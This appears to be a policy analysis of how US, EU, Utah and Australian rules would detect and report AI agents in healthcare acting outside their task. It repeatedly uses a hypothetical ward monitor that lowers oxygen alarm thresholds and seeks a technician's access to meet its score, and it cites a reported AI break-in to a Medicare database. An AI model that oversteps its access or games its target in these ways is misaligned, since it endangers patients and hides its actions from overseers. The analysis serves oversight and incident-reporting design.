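A device's intended use is the purpose its maker gives it, as shown by its labelling, instructions and marketing. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device in intended use, technology and performance.

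This works well for an insulin controller, which can do little except its stated job, but less well for a language model with a narrow job, because the model's abilities may be much broader than its legal description. Legal status can also change while the technology stays the same. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a single marketing claim can be enough to change it.

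US law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including hospital administrative software and some decision support whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. The FDA relaxed its policy on decision support in January 2026. It still oversees software that replaces clinical judgment or influences time-critical care, according to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026). The ward monitor is probably regulated because its advice affects how soon nurses notice a deteriorating patient. An agent that only plans nurses' shifts might be exempt as administrative software, even if its login also gave it access to the page for the oxygen thresholds.

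Responsibility is least clear when a hospital gives a general-purpose model a login and a paragraph of instructions. The model's developer may never have claimed a medical purpose, and the hospital may not consider itself a manufacturer, so there may be no written intended use against which to judge the model's actions. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, however, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the duties of its provider, so a hospital could become the legal provider of an AI system it set up to monitor a ward.

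### What US manufacturers and hospitals must report

US manufacturers must report to the FDA, normally within 30 days, when they learn that one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Under the regulation, a malfunction is any failure to perform as intended. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions.

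So the supplier must sometimes report an unintended action even if it harms nobody. Suppose a nurse finds the lowered oxygen thresholds and restores them before any patient suffers. The supplier would probably have to report this, because a repeat could easily kill someone. But this rule doesn't require the hospital to tell the supplier, which may never find out. If the monitor had instead broken into a database of national totals, as in the Medicare case, no patient would have been at risk and the rule would not require anyone to report it.

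The FDA also controls changes to a device after it reaches the market. Manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how they will assess them, and then make those changes without a new submission. The plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresees, so it would not cover a ward monitor that starts asking technicians for access when nobody has updated it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a similar problem with the FDA's quality rules. After release, a design change triggers new checks under those rules, but a generative model's performance can drift without one.

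### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on medical devices that use AI to generate text, images or other content. The paper covers AI agents, but states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

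According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA thinks some agents could qualify as devices and others may not. The agency proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. Manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device rather than the general model inside it.

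Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten kinds of test in the proposal. One checks whether a device stays within its scope despite hostile prompts, hidden instructions or a long conversation that drifts off topic. Another checks whether an agent plans within safe limits, recognises errors in its tools and stops for human approval before an irreversible step. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so it would benefit if companies needed such tests.

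These are the closest the proposal comes to testing for out-of-task interventions. However, the scope test mostly concerns pressure from users or text, whereas the ward monitor left its task because doing so improved its score. Testers could test for that situation by giving a copy of the monitor a difficult alarm target and an unprotected settings page.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is released in return for closer monitoring afterwards. There is a good argument for this when the behaviour is rare, because a test of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of catching an agent that oversteps once in 10,000 runs. But none of the monitoring options that Innolitics lists (repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of a sample of cases, and checks for drift) compares every action with a written scope.

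It's unclear whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. In June, the Congressional Research Service wrote that it did not appear to have done so, but Innolitics cites the December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, which has a conversational language model on the outside and a fixed protocol on the inside. The two sources may disagree about what counts as a generative AI device. UpDoc is also a good example of a general model confined by the software around it.

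Binding rules could take years. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reports that the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 include a first draft of guidance on generative AI and a final version of its 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their use.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets much more explicit duties for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage and safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

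Four articles deal with watching and reporting:

- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to trained people with the authority to act. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if normal use may present a risk.
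- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

An incident counts as serious under the Act only if it leads to harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation has its own reporting system for harm to health. That system is already in force and also covers events that might have led to death or a serious decline in health.

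The table shows how these rules apply if a nurse restores the thresholds in time, assuming that the ward monitor is a regulated device and that the postponed duties are in force.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Would they have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Manufacturer | Probably, because a repeat could kill |
| US device reporting | Hospital | No, but it may |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Probably, because it might have led to serious harm |
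| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | No, unless it breached fundamental rights |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Probably, because normal use created a risk |

Any report under these rules depends on somebody noticing the change and connecting it to the monitor. If the log records the change under the night technician's name, the hospital may treat it as a staff error and tell nobody. A manufacturer that reports it could call it an unexpected change of settings, as it would a software bug. None of these rules requires the manufacturer to find out whether the change helped the monitor meet its target.

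The AI Act's logging duty could still help, because investigators need the logs to rerun the case on a copy of the system. Keeping the logs for six months would have been enough in the Medicare case, where OpenAI recorded the break-in about two months after it happened.

Privacy law fills part of the gap. If an agent gets into patients' records without permission, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the responsible organisation to notify the authorities within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. This rule covers some interventions that cause no physical harm, but not access to aggregate statistics.

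### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah relaxes some state rules for Doctronic through a regulatory sandbox, in return for reports from the company. The agreement limits which drugs Doctronic's AI system may renew, and physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.

By the company's own count, the system completed at most about 26% of requests between January and September 2026. The rate may be low because the system cautiously passes difficult cases to doctors, or because it can't handle many ordinary ones.

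The figures also give little evidence of how the system performs without supervision. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two classes of medicine can have passed the initial review, because three would need 750 renewals and the system completed fewer than 600. If these renewals were spread evenly over five classes, physicians would have reviewed all of them.

A physician who compares a renewal with the patient's history should notice a changed dose or an excluded drug, but would not notice that the system had opened another database unless the review included a log of its actions. Utah's arrangement is therefore better at checking the prescription than at checking how the system produced it. The pilot has nevertheless alarmed the state's medical board. Utah can relax only its own rules, not federal device law.

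### When a person must approve an action

Most proposals for clinical agents set approval thresholds by the type of action rather than by a number. The FDA's discussion paper places each function on a grid with two axes. One is what the system does, which can be giving information, urging a particular action, acting under a clinician's supervision, or acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could do. In the paper's examples, which Innolitics relays, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting basal insulin also ranks as high risk, although it is only information.

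Thongprayoon and colleagues would let kidney-care agents propose or carry out actions within permitted limits and have them refer other cases to clinicians. The FDA paper's test for agents sets the limit at irreversible actions.

For the ward monitor, a hospital could let it recommend gaps within the ward's maximum without approval, require a doctor's approval for any change to standing orders, and block its access to the sensor settings. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would not be enough. That rule would have allowed the monitor's message to the night technician, because the message did no damage by itself and the technician could have ignored it. The hospital should also require approval for any request for new access, however harmless it looks.

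Government guidance is stricter for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and valves. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise against using language models to make safety decisions in these systems. They also recommend human oversight, a way for systems to fail safely, and designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI standing access to that network.

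In a water treatment plant built this way, the AI could read chlorine levels and recommend a change, but an operator would have to make it. The guidance is voluntary and mainly about prevention. Following it would make it harder for the AI to act on its own, but would not guarantee that anyone outside the plant heard about an attempt.

### Responsibility for actions that clinicians did not take

Human approval moves some of the burden onto staff. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany. Both groups expected to remain responsible for an agent's actions, even when the agent had made the decision. One physician said, "I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'"

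Doctors spoke more about being accountable for a bad outcome, while nurses spoke more about noticing the error and dealing with the patient. One nurse expected to keep thinking about the system after finishing her own work because it would still be running. Some participants feared losing control of their jobs, but others thought they would simply become supervisors. The participants were volunteers and mostly described what they expected rather than what had happened to them.

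*Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found that accountability and liability were among the leading themes, though only 12 of the sources dealt with systems that were clearly agents.

It is fair to hold people responsible for a system's action only if they have a realistic chance to see and stop it. A night nurse who can't open the sensor settings can't supervise a monitor that changes them. Staff who expect to be blamed may also hesitate to report a change that harmed nobody, and the reporting rules are most likely to miss those cases. Several people interviewed by Mache and colleagues wanted clear limits on what the system could do alone, an explanation of its actions and a way to override it. The AI Act requires overseers to have training and authority, which would meet part of that demand.

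### Australia after the Medicare case

Australia may be the first country to design a reporting duty around an actual case of an AI system acting outside its task. After the Medicare break-in, the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It was also considering whether the break-in had violated Australian law. Information Age reported from the parliamentary hearing in October that the government was considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome. By December, according to Information Age, the break-in had strengthened the government's argument for AI safety legislation in 2027.

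Such a rule could cover cases that medical-device law leaves out, because a break-in would be reportable even if no patient was ever at risk. The deadline would matter, since about four weeks passed between OpenAI's internal record of the incident and its email to Services Australia. That delay would have met the 30-day deadline that US device manufacturers normally get, but not the AI Act's 15-day deadline. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the inquiry that the company had waited to establish more of the facts and had learned to notify people sooner, even with partial information.

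It also matters who receives the report. After OpenAI's email, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A single reporting address with staff on duty would have shortened the delay.

A duty limited to cybersecurity could still miss the ward monitor, which did not break in because the night technician gave it access. To cover that case, the law would have to include any action outside an agent's written scope that could have caused serious harm, whether or not the agent had permission to log in. Hospitals would then need to write those scopes, and suppliers would have to hand over logs showing when an agent had exceeded them.
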